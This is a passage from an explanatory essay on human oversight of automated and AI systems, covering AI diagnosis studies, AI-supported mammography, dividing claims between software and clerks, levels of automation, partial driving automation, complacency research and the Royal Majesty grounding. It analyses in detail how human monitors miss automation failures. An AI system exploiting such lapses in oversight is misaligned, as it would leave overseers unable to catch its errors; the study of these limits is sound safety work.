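This is a fairer test than a multiple-choice exam, because deciding what to ask is a large part of diagnosis. But it compared the machine with individual physicians, and no physician reviewed the machine's diagnoses, so the results can't be used to estimate *c* or *f*. Because the machine was wrong in 17% of the difficult cases, a reviewing physician would need to be about five times as likely to change a wrong diagnosis as a right one for the review to improve accuracy.

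The physicians' score of 36% doesn't show whether they could do that. It may be much easier to see that a proposed disease doesn't fit the test results than to think of the right one. But a physician might also replace a correct, surprising diagnosis with a more familiar one, and many correct diagnoses will be surprising when the cases are chosen for their difficulty.

The study is also a limited guide to hospitals because it didn't include teams of specialists and could not measure what happened to patients. Every journal case had a disease to find, so the scores don't show how often the machine would diagnose an illness in a healthy person. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but EconoTimes reports that researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones. If so, the study will again measure the system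 and the physicians separately.

Researchers at the same hospital and Harvard Medical School published another comparison of this kind in April. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) illustrates it with a patient who got worse after treatment for a blood clot in the lungs. The medical team suspected the drug wasn't working, while the AI found a history of lupus in the records and correctly suspected that this explained the symptoms. A doctor who had seen that suggestion could have followed it up, but the comparison scored doctors and the AI separately, so it didn't measure how often doctors would follow up the AI's suggestions, whether right or wrong.

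### Radiologists working with AI

A Swedish trial called MASAI tested doctors and AI working together on real patients. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast-cancer screening. According to Lund University, software in the trial's AI group gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

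*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in January, reports the trial's full results. In 2021 and 2022, the trial randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. The AI group had 53,043 women and the other had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other. False alarms were no more common with AI, as 98.5% of the women without cancer in both groups got a clear result, according to the summary from France's Institut national du cancer.

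The researchers could not tell on the day of a screening which cancers it had missed, so they counted interval cancers, which are found between one screening and the next. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, or roughly 82 and 93 women. This difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, and it did.

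Screening can detect a larger share of cancers by finding small ones that would never have harmed anybody, and women who have surgery for these don't benefit. A fall in interval cancers would be better evidence than a rise in detection that screening had caught dangerous cancers earlier, but the fall here was small.

Even so, the result is good for this arrangement, because radiologists also had less to read. Interim results showed a 44% cut in their reading workload, as ecancer reported in January 2026. The trial can't show whether the radiologists improved on the software, because no group had its scans read by software alone. It also can't separate the effect of sorting the scans from that of marking them, since the AI group had both.

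### Splitting the cases

The Swedish software directed radiologists' attention to the scans most likely to need it. An organisation can go further and let the machine decide some cases alone, while people decide the rest.

The benefits office's 1,000 claims show why this can work. Suppose that eight of the software's 40 errors are among the 800 claims it rates as easy, and 32 are among the 200 it rates as hard. As before, the clerk corrects 30% of errors and makes 2% of correct decisions wrong when reviewing, and gets 10% of claims wrong when deciding alone.

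| Arrangement | Errors in 800 easy claims | Errors in 200 hard claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk decides everything | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clerk reviews everything | 21 | 26 | 47 |
| Software decides everything | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Software decides easy claims, clerk reviews hard ones | 8 | 26 | 34 |
| Software decides easy claims, clerk decides hard ones | 8 | 20 | 28 |

Having the clerk review every claim works badly because of the easy claims. The software gets only 1% of those wrong, so the clerk has few errors to correct and many chances to change a right answer to a wrong one. The software gets 16% of the hard claims wrong, so the clerk's review is useful there. The clerk does even better by deciding the hard claims without seeing the software's answer, and handles only a fifth as many claims as when reviewing everything.

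The last row depends on the clerk being better than the software at the hard claims. If clerks also find those claims hard and get 20% of them wrong, the total rises to 48, and the office would do better to leave everything to the software. Before splitting the work, the office needs to know how accurate clerks are on the particular claims they would receive, not just their average accuracy over all claims.

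There is little direct evidence on dividing work between people and AI. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis gave them separate parts of a task in advance. The combined effect was favourable, at 0.22, but it came from four comparisons and the true effect could easily be zero or negative. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour did better relative to the stronger party alone than those without. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such features without correcting for the number of tests, and treat this result as a hypothesis for future experiments. Both findings also concern dividing tasks into parts, which is only loosely related to assigning whole cases to either a person or an AI.

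How well a split works depends on how well the claims are sorted. A convincing forgery may make the software more confident, which sends the claim to the pile that no clerk sees. The office can base some of the sorting on facts that don't depend on the software's confidence, such as the size of the payment or whether the decision is a refusal. It can also have clerks decide a random sample of the easy claims from scratch. This check takes time to reveal a problem, because a sample of 40 easy claims would contain fewer than one error on average. Even if the software were getting twice as many wrong as the office believed, a sample of that size would have about a 45% chance of containing no errors.

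## Choosing how far to automate a function

Dividing the claims between software and clerks doesn't settle how much the software should do on each claim that a clerk handles. It could lay out the evidence, recommend a decision, or refuse the claim unless the clerk objects. Engineers often describe such choices with a scale from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated its ten levels in 2000, roughly as follows:

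| Level | What the computer does | A doubtful claim in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The clerk decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers every option | It lists grant, refuse, ask for evidence and refer to the fraud team |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It leaves only refuse and ask for evidence |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends a refusal |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | It sends the refusal when the clerk clicks |
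| 6 | Acts unless a person vetoes in time | It sends the refusal at five o'clock unless the clerk stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells a person | It sends the refusal and notifies the clerk |
| 8 | Acts, and tells a person who asks | The clerk can look the refusal up |
| 9 | Acts, and tells a person if it decides to | It reports only refusals that it rates as unusual |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people | The clerk has no part |

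The clerk moves from being in the loop to being on the loop between levels 5 and 6. If the clerk is off sick, a claim at level 5 waits, but at level 6 the system sends the claimant a refusal that nobody has read.

The scale mostly covers choosing and acting. An office could be at level 2, where the clerk picks freely from a full list of options, even though the software had already left half the evidence out of the file. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore gave a separate level to each of the four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing, and acting. They called the functions stages because each feeds the next.

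### One aid at four stages

A system that helps drivers avoid hitting the car in front could stop at any of the four stages:

| Stage | What the aid does | What the driver still does |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Highlights the car ahead on a display | Judges whether the gap is closing too fast |
| Analysing | Works out the time to a collision and sounds a warning | Decides whether to brake or steer |
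| Choosing | Tells the driver to brake | Presses the pedal |
| Acting | Brakes | Can override it |

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) and a stationary car is 45 metres ahead. At that speed, they would collide in three seconds. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared would stop the car in about 16 metres, so the driver has to start braking within the first 29 metres, or 1.9 seconds. A driver who is watching the road can probably respond to a warning in that time. A driver who first has to look up from a phone may not, in which case only the last version of the aid would help.

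Designers can also vary the level of automation within a stage. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) gives the example of a collision aid for pilots. At the analysis stage, it might show all the nearby aircraft or only the most threatening one. At the decision stage, it might offer a choice between climbing and turning left, or order a climb.

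The degree of automation combines the two ideas. It rises when a machine does more within a stage or also takes on a later stage. This ranks many systems, but not all. One claims system might hide every document it considers irrelevant and recommend nothing, while another shows the whole file and suggests a decision. The first automates more of an early stage and the second automates part of a later one, so neither has a clearly higher degree.

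### What more automation costs when it fails

In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the versions by degree of automation, with manual work at 0 and the automated versions numbered upwards from 1. Then they ranked the same versions by their results, counting two as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is +1 if they match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

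| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation went with better routine results but worse results after a failure. Reported workload tended to fall, although it rose sharply in two of the experiments. Situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next) also tended to fall. Wickens calls the overall pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

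The harm seemed to begin when automation went beyond helping people understand a situation and also helped them choose what to do. Six of the experiments compared these two kinds of automation. In these, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure is large, but it comes from at most three of the six experiments. One explanation is that people remember a situation better when they have had to choose their own actions in it.

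One of the 18 experiments, which Wickens also covered in the NASA talk, shows how the trade-off can arise. People used three camera views to steer a simulated robotic arm, of the kind NASA uses, past obstacles and towards a target. Some did it by hand, some had an orange line showing the correct path, and some had an autopilot that followed the line. Everyone practised for several hours with equipment that worked perfectly. On the seventh trial of the experiment, the system received the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the proximity warning also failed.

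When everything worked, people were faster and more accurate with the line than by hand, and did better still with the autopilot. When the coordinates were wrong, the autopilot group did worst, while the performance of people using the line suffered little. Loss of awareness may not fully explain this, because automating the last stage also removes a step at which a person might have hesitated. An autopilot with wrong coordinates drives the arm into the table unless somebody stops it, whereas a wrong line does nothing until a person follows it.

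*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) supports the same conclusion. In one version of its task, a computer found and identified targets while the pilot controlled the weapon's release. In another, the computer did everything. Tracking errors were lower in both versions than under manual control, but pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they still made the final decision.

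In the meta-analysis, each increase in automation seemed to bring some extra risk, so it doesn't support the common advice to pick a medium degree. Its narrower advice was to keep people involved in choosing and acting if they will have to take over. In the benefits office, the software would assemble the file and flag the unexplained £400 a month, and the clerk would decide what to do about it.

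### The dispute over control rooms

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that such advice applies to skilled professionals. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they trace their "disillusionment" with models based on levels of automation to four studies.

Most of the people in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the experiments used anyone else, and that in one of those, military staff did a task outside their expertise. Results from the four differed even for routine performance: more automation improved it in one, worsened it in another, and had no significant link to it in the other two.

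Jamieson and Skraaning's main evidence comes from a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), licensed crews carried out realistic procedures by hand and with three degrees of help from software. During the procedures, a pressure relief valve failed to close. Greater automation did not significantly change the crews' workload or how well they dealt with the valve. Their situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

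Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. The valve stuck, but the software that guided the crew through the procedure kept working, and good software might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve. A proper test would have made the software itself go wrong, for example by recommending the wrong step.

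They had other objections too. The awareness questionnaire asked which readings were important, and an experienced operator might know that without having noticed what the readings were. Only eight crews took part, so the study could have missed a real effect, and it did not measure routine performance to compare with performance after the failure. The crews' own ratings also suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

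The objection about the valve is strong but not decisive. The stuck valve also prevented the software from moving to its next step, so the crew did lose some of the software's help. In many real failures, too, a broken part or a bad sensor leaves sound software unable to do its job. The objection about numbers is weaker now because Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios and again found no effect on response time or performance.

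The evidence, mainly from laboratory work with novices, still supports a warning that people do worse when an aid fails if it had been choosing or acting for them. Nobody has shown that the effect is as large for trained crews, or that it always occurs. But the software in the control-room study never gave wrong advice, so a hospital can't take the study as reassurance about software that recommends the wrong drug.

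A second experiment in Wickens's talk comes closer to that case. In it, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a run of good advice, the aid directed an aircraft into the path of another. People did much worse on this first failure than when the aid was right, but the drop was much smaller for the half who also had a display showing the aircraft's heights from the side. The display helped a little even when the advice was good, so there may be ways to limit the effect of a failure without automating less. The experiment did not include an aid that stopped at the analysis stage, so it can't show whether the display made this aid as safe as one that automated less.

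People who design and run complex systems have found the scales less useful than researchers have. Jamieson and Skraaning describe how several airlines wrote policies around a simple ladder of automation levels, then dropped it after finding that pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit on a ladder. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody did.

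### Weighing good days against bad ones

A rough calculation can help an organisation choose between a lower and a higher degree of automation. Let *G* be the organisation's gain from the higher degree each time the machine works, *L* its extra loss each time the machine fails, and *p* the probability of failure. The higher degree is worthwhile if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, that is, if *p* is less than *G* / (*G* + *L*).

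Suppose the benefits office would save £2 of a clerk's time per claim by having software recommend decisions as well as organise the evidence. Each wrong recommendation makes the clerk more likely to make a mistake, which adds an average of £150 in appeals and hardship. The savings equal the added costs when about 1.3% of recommendations are wrong. Recommendations are therefore slightly worthwhile if the software gets 1% of claims wrong, but at 2% the office should use it only to organise the evidence.

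*L* is harder to measure than *G*. A supplier can measure *G* in an ordinary week, but the office can learn *L* only by watching what clerks do when the software is wrong. *L* may also grow as failures become rarer and clerks get less practice at handling them. The calculation is no guide when a single failure could kill somebody, because the savings from days when the software works do not compensate the victim.

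### Partial automation in cars

In cars, the danger from human inattention could be greatest at an intermediate level of automation. With partial automation (SAE Level 2), the car gathers and analyses information, chooses what to do and does it, while the driver watches for failures. More automation improves ordinary driving but may leave the driver less prepared for an emergency. Full automation removes that problem because nobody has to take over, although the car can still crash through its own mistakes.

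Google reached a similar conclusion after it let employees commute, in about 2013, with a system that drove on motorways under their supervision. Cameras in the cars recorded some of them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. Google gave up on the idea and worked on cars that would not need a driver's attention, a project that became Waymo.

American investigators have found the same behaviour in crashes. In March 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, steered out of its lane on a California motorway and hit a barrier at about 70 mph, killing the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had not braked or steered, and had probably been distracted by a game on a phone. The board blamed the limits of Autopilot and the driver's over-reliance on it, and criticised Tesla's way of checking that drivers were paying attention.

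The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, finished a larger investigation of Autopilot in April 2024. In 211 of the 467 relevant crashes it identified, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. This is good evidence about how the system fails, but not about how often, because the investigators started from crashes. They could not compare these crashes with the ones Autopilot had helped drivers avoid, or with the ones the same drivers would have had without it.

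*Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies comparing driving with and without partial automation. They covered 1,482 drivers, about half of them on real roads and the rest in simulators. Partial automation made no overall difference to mental workload. The effort of supervising it may have replaced any effort it saved.

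Drivers looked away from the road more when the system was on, by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. They also did more side tasks, such as texting, but this result came mainly from three simulator samples, where the effect was large. Seven samples on real roads showed a small difference that could have been due to chance. Some studies that found no effect on side tasks also appear to have gone unpublished, so the overall average for side tasks may be too high.

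One study in the review collected data from two groups of drivers for at least a year. With automation on, the 30 drivers in one group looked away more and did more visual and manual tasks, while the 120 in the other did not. Long use evidently doesn't distract everyone equally. None of these studies measured crash rates, and a driver who glances at a billboard on an empty road may be in no danger.

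### The case for keeping the driver

The strongest evidence for putting some automation in a car that a person drives comes from collision aids. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without them. Cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than cars with no aid, and cars that also braked automatically did so 50% less often.

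Automatic braking leaves the driver driving and takes over for a second or two when the driver has failed. It does nothing on almost every journey, so drivers have little opportunity to lose touch with the road. On a simple reading of the trade-off, it would be riskier than a warning because it automates the final stage, but the degree of automation probably matters less here than whether the machine is doing the routine work or standing by. An office could copy this arrangement by letting clerks decide claims as usual and having software hold back any payment ten times the normal amount.

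The case for Level 2 itself is weaker. The Insurance Institute reported in 2024 little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that features such as automatic braking already prevent. Tesla's published figures, in which cars using Autopilot go much further between crashes than the average American car, are not a fair test. People use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and Teslas are newer than the average car. A fair test would compare the same models and similar drivers on the same roads.

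The evidence therefore doesn't show that partial automation is the worst level of automation to stop at. There is good reason to think that it makes some drivers less attentive, and little evidence that steering assistance saves enough lives to make up for this. But nobody has shown that partial automation leads to more crashes overall than driving the same car with only automatic braking.

### What driverless taxis can show

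Waymo's taxis have no driver whose attention can lapse, and they have now covered enough miles to compare with human drivers. Waymo reports that over 96 million driverless miles to June 2025, its taxis had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same cities, and 80% fewer causing any injury.

Serious crashes are rare, so the first figure is less precise than it looks. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, the estimated reduction in serious-injury crashes was 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. Deaths are even harder to compare because they are rarer. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would have had roughly one in the distance Waymo's cars had covered by June 2025. With so few expected, a count of zero or two would be very weak evidence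 of how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers.

Waymo's own researchers made the comparison, although the company publishes data that others can check. The researchers adjusted for city and road type, but the human figures include drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars without automatic braking. Beating that average benefits anyone crossing the street, but it doesn't show that the taxis are safer than a sober, alert driver in a new car. The taxis also drove mostly on city streets in places with little snow, and staff could advise them remotely when they got stuck.

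One company's record also doesn't carry over to another. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. A human driver would probably have known she was under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

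These figures also compare full automation with ordinary driving, so they can't show whether partial automation is worse than either. They do show that a company can skip the stage at which a person supervises a nearly capable machine, at least in public service. Waymo still used trained safety drivers for testing, so its own staff faced the supervision problem for a time. An organisation that automates office work can skip the same stage. For example, it can test software on old claims with known outcomes, then let it decide a narrow class of claims alone, without ever asking clerks to approve thousands of decisions that are nearly always right.

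### Changing the degree with the workload

The degree of automation can change during use. With adaptive automation, the machine takes on more work when a person is overloaded and returns it when the workload falls. An air traffic controller might space aircraft without help on a calm morning and get recommendations in a storm. If the person decides when to switch, engineers usually call the automation adaptable. The airlines that dropped their ladders of automation levels and let pilots pick a suitable combination of features chose adaptable automation.

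Handing some work back to people can keep them alert. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people monitor an automated system during a long session, and had some of them do the task by hand for ten minutes in the middle. Those who did were better at spotting the system's failures afterwards. The benefits office could try having clerks decide a few claims a day from scratch.

A machine that changes its own degree of automation needs a trigger for doing so, and workload is a poor one because it is hard to measure. Vasta and Biondi found that reaction times suggested slightly more workload with partial automation, drivers' own ratings leaned toward less, and physical signs such as heart rate showed no difference. Reaction times are also ambiguous, because both overloaded and bored people respond slowly. A system that took over whenever reactions slowed might leave a bored driver with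 too little to do to stay awake.

Simpler triggers, such as the number of aircraft in a sector or claims in a queue, avoid that problem but reduce human oversight when people are busiest. Suppose the benefits office lets its software send refusals without approval whenever more than 500 claims are waiting. Those are the days when clerks have the least time to notice its mistakes. A clerk who doesn't notice that the approval step has been dropped may also assume that a refusal is still waiting for approval when the claimant already has the letter.

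Many partly automated cars drive themselves on easy roads but hand control back to the driver when the lane markings disappear or the weather turns bad. This may be unavoidable if the system can't handle those conditions, but it gives the driver more work just when driving gets harder.

A safer plan for the benefits office would be to decide in advance which functions the software may take over from clerks. On busy days, it could sort documents, send reminders, and grant straightforward claims if the office can recover any overpayments without causing hardship. A clerk would still decide every refusal, even if the queue grew. A team leader would make the switch, tell everyone, and switch back at an agreed time, so that clerks don't have to work out from the screen which decisions are theirs.

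## Why people stop checking a reliable machine

However much the benefits office automates, someone will probably have to watch for the software's mistakes. If the software gets 1% of claims wrong, a clerk has to review a hundred files, on average, to find one error. After a few months, the clerk may become complacent and check less often than the software's errors warrant.

The term "complacency" comes from aviation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes a 1976 definition from NASA's system for reporting flying incidents, which describes it as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". At that time, no experiment had shown that automation makes people less watchful.

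### Three tasks at once

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first such evidence. Participants flew a simple simulated aircraft on a personal computer. They used a joystick to keep a target centred, kept two fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised a computer that monitored four gauges.

Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges drifted from the middle. Usually the computer detected this, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. After that the fault disappeared by itself, so a participant who had missed it might never find out.

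For some participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 of the 16 faults detected in every ten minutes (87.5%) or 9 of them (56.25%). For the others, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. People caught 82% of the computer's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant. This difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures, whether reliability varied or not.

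Participants whose machine was a constant 56% reliable did no better at catching its failures than those whose machine was a constant 87.5% reliable, although they had seven failures to catch every ten minutes instead of two. This fits awkwardly with the usual summary, that people stop checking a machine because it is reliable. Participants did worse when the machine's reliability never changed. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this, on the theory that people form a fixed opinion of a device early on if it always behaves the same way. The experiment supports the prediction but doesn't prove the theory, and it can't show what happens at 99% or 99.9%, where real equipment often operates.

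The effect was large enough to outweigh a difference in how many faults the machines detected. A machine that detects 87.5% of faults, watched by someone who catches a third of the rest, leaves about 8 faults in 100 uncorrected. The alternating machine detected only 72% on average, but the person watching it caught 82% of the rest, so about 5 in 100 went uncorrected.

For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automatic detection. People who had worked with automation of constant reliability got better at spotting faults but didn't catch up with the others.

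Even the more reliable machine in this experiment failed once every five minutes, too often for any airline to accept. Molloy and Parasuraman therefore ran a study in 1996 in which the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. People with other tasks were more likely to miss that failure than people who only monitored, and more likely to miss it when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

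In 1999, de Waard and colleagues tested 20 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself in a close convoy until its automatic control failed, and the driver had to take over to avoid closing to within 0.1 metres of the car in front. Only half took over. This result is often cited as evidence of complacency, and it may be, but drivers also rated the condition in which the control failed as the riskiest. Some may have noticed the gap shrinking and trusted the system to deal with it, which is a different failure from not looking.

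### Where the attention goes

The participants who missed two-thirds of the failures were busy the whole time, so laziness doesn't explain the misses. They shifted their attention from the gauges to the tasks that needed it. When they neglected the joystick, the target drifted away at once, and when they neglected the fuel, the tanks visibly ran low. Neglecting the gauges usually had no consequence, because the computer dealt with the fault.

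The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), by Parasuraman and Manzey, reaches the same conclusion from a larger body of studies. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. The resulting shift of attention also contributes to automation bias, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice.

Even people looking in the right direction can miss failures. In a 1997 experiment, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the screen, directly beside the work participants were doing by hand, and they still missed failures.

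According to Parasuraman and Manzey, both experts and novices become complacent, and simple practice doesn't fix it. Practice at supervising a good machine consists mostly of checks that find nothing, so people learn to see checking as a waste of time. This lesson is especially misleading when missed errors leave no trace, as with the simulated gauges. If the benefits office wrongly refuses somebody who never appeals, the clerk who approved the refusal will remember it as another correct decision. Ten years of such experience could make the clerk more confident but no better at spotting errors.

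### Long watches and rare targets

Two older findings suggest that giving someone nothing to do but monitor would not solve the problem for long.

One reason is the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to detect signals the longer they keep watch. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported an experiment modelled on the work of wartime radar operators. People watched a pointer that moved round a blank dial one step at a time and occasionally jumped two steps. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second.

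Researchers long attributed the decline to people having too little to do and becoming drowsy. Grier and colleagues (2003) cite contrary evidence that people who have done these tasks find them tedious but mentally demanding. If so, an overseer told to try harder has to draw on mental capacity that is already running out. Sharpe and Tyndall go further in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* and argue that perfect vigilance is impossible.

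People who only watched the simulated gauges did well, but their sessions lasted just 30 minutes, the pointers were fairly easy to see, and a failure occurred at least every few minutes.

People also miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when the targets are equally easy to see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

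Trained professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe reported adding known cancer cases to a hospital's ordinary breast screening, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases were cancers.

When an organisation improves its software so that it gets 1% of claims wrong instead of 4%, a clerk who used to correct 30% of the errors may correct a smaller share, without becoming any less skilled or conscientious. But people searching for rare targets also tend to raise fewer false alarms, so the clerk would probably spoil fewer correct decisions too. The office would need to measure again how often the clerk corrects errors and how often the clerk spoils correct decisions to know whether the review is still worth having.

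### Whether a miss proves complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that infrequent checks can be the right policy for a reliable machine, because attention given to checking it isn't available for other tasks. If *p* is the probability that the machine is wrong, *c* the chance that a check would find and fix the error, and *L* the loss if nobody does, then a check prevents an expected loss of *pcL*. The check is worthwhile only if that is more than the loss from taking attention away from other tasks.

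Suppose the benefits office's software prints the wrong address on one letter in 5,000, and each wrong address costs £100 to put right. Even a perfect check would save an average of only 2p a letter. If each check takes a minute of a clerk's time, which costs about 40p, the clerk shouldn't check the addresses. In a year with 50,000 letters, about ten will then go to the wrong address. Anyone who investigates one of those ten will find that a clerk had the letter on the screen and didn't look at the address, and may well call the clerk complacent for following a sensible policy.

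A missed signal therefore doesn't prove complacency. A critic has to show that the person checked less often than the best policy would require. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, a page in an aviation safety reference, adds that this best rate is very hard to determine, and that a person can look often enough and still fail to recognise a faint signal. Moray and Inagaki also objected on moral grounds. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they argue that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the real fault may be poor design.

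*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, by Bagheri and Jamieson, was an attempt to supply the missing standard for the flight simulation. Their model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks, and the best way was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than they could have. But these people became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. The result depends on the penalties chosen for the model, and a designer who thought a missed fault was a disaster would choose different ones.

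The instructions in the original experiment also support the critics' case. Parasuraman and colleagues told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the computer would watch the gauges, but also that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed. Participants who only occasionally looked at the gauges were at least partly following the instructions. But the instructions can't explain the main result, because both groups received the same ones and one group caught far more failures than the other.

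Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) answered the objection more directly. In their simulated control room, an aid diagnosed faults, and people could open various readings to check each diagnosis. The researchers knew which readings a person needed to verify it, so they could measure how much of the necessary checking people did, even when the aid was right. They found that people checked too little. Setting a fixed standard for each diagnosis avoids the problem of the best rate, although a busy operator might still have good reason to fall short of that standard.

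Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, argue that "complacency" replaces one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour down into measurable parts. They add that nobody can prove such an explanation wrong, and that people start applying it to situations it was never meant for. Dekker returned to the point in *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015), drawing on John Flach's earlier warning about circular reasoning. An investigator says a crew lost track of the situation because they were complacent, but infers the complacency from the fact that they lost track.

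Aerossurance reports that British investigators who reviewed accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005 attributed 75% of them partly to "complacency and over familiarity". This suggests that the label can be applied so broadly that it gives the railway very little help in deciding what to change.

Defenders of similar concepts, such as situation awareness and trust, reply that researchers can define them by what they measure, and that many experiments then give consistent results. That reply is fair for laboratory experiments. Researchers can see that one group caught 33% of failures and the other 82% without knowing what the participants were thinking, and the results could have been different. The reply is much weaker for accident reports, because the investigator has only a single miss and no second group to compare it with. The useful questions there are what the person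 was looking at and why that seemed reasonable at the time.

### The *Royal Majesty*

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Soon afterwards, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver gave a brief alarm, which nobody noticed, and began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading, without allowing for wind or current. The autopilot kept steering by those estimates. At about 22:25 the next day, the ship ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was.

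*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes officers who plotted the ship's position every hour but took every position from the GPS. The master kept visiting the bridge to look at the chart and the radar's map display, which relied on the same GPS data. These visits looked like an independent check on the officers, but if the data were wrong, the master would be misled too.

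On the last evening, the chief officer expected to pass a buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. At about 18:45, an echo appeared on the radar at the expected time and place, and the chief officer took it for the buoy. Glare from the setting sun made it impossible to see the object that produced the echo. When the master telephoned to ask about the buoy, the chief officer said that the ship had passed it and that the radar had detected it. The chief officer didn't mention that nobody had seen the buoy, and the master didn't ask.

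A second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights to port. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. When the master asked whether the next buoy had come into sight, the second officer said yes, but later admitted this was untrue.

The ship also carried Loran-C, an older system that fixed a position from land-based radio stations. Near the American coast, the Loran-C and GPS positions should have agreed to within about 500 metres. The chief officer testified to comparing them at 17:00 and 18:00 and finding them a mile apart, which is hard to reconcile with how far off course the ship must already have been. The second officer did not normally use Loran-C to check the GPS.

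The officers made errors, and the second officer's were serious. By then there was strong evidence that something was wrong, so skipping checks was no longer sensible. But the NTSB also named the cruise line's failure to train its officers in the automated bridge system, and faults in the system's design and procedures, as part of the probable cause. The company had given its officers equipment that could lose its satellite signal and continue to show a precise position. Training could have taught them this, and an alarm that compared the GPS with Loran-C could have alerted them before dark.

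Nobody was hurt. The damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

### The test car in Tempe

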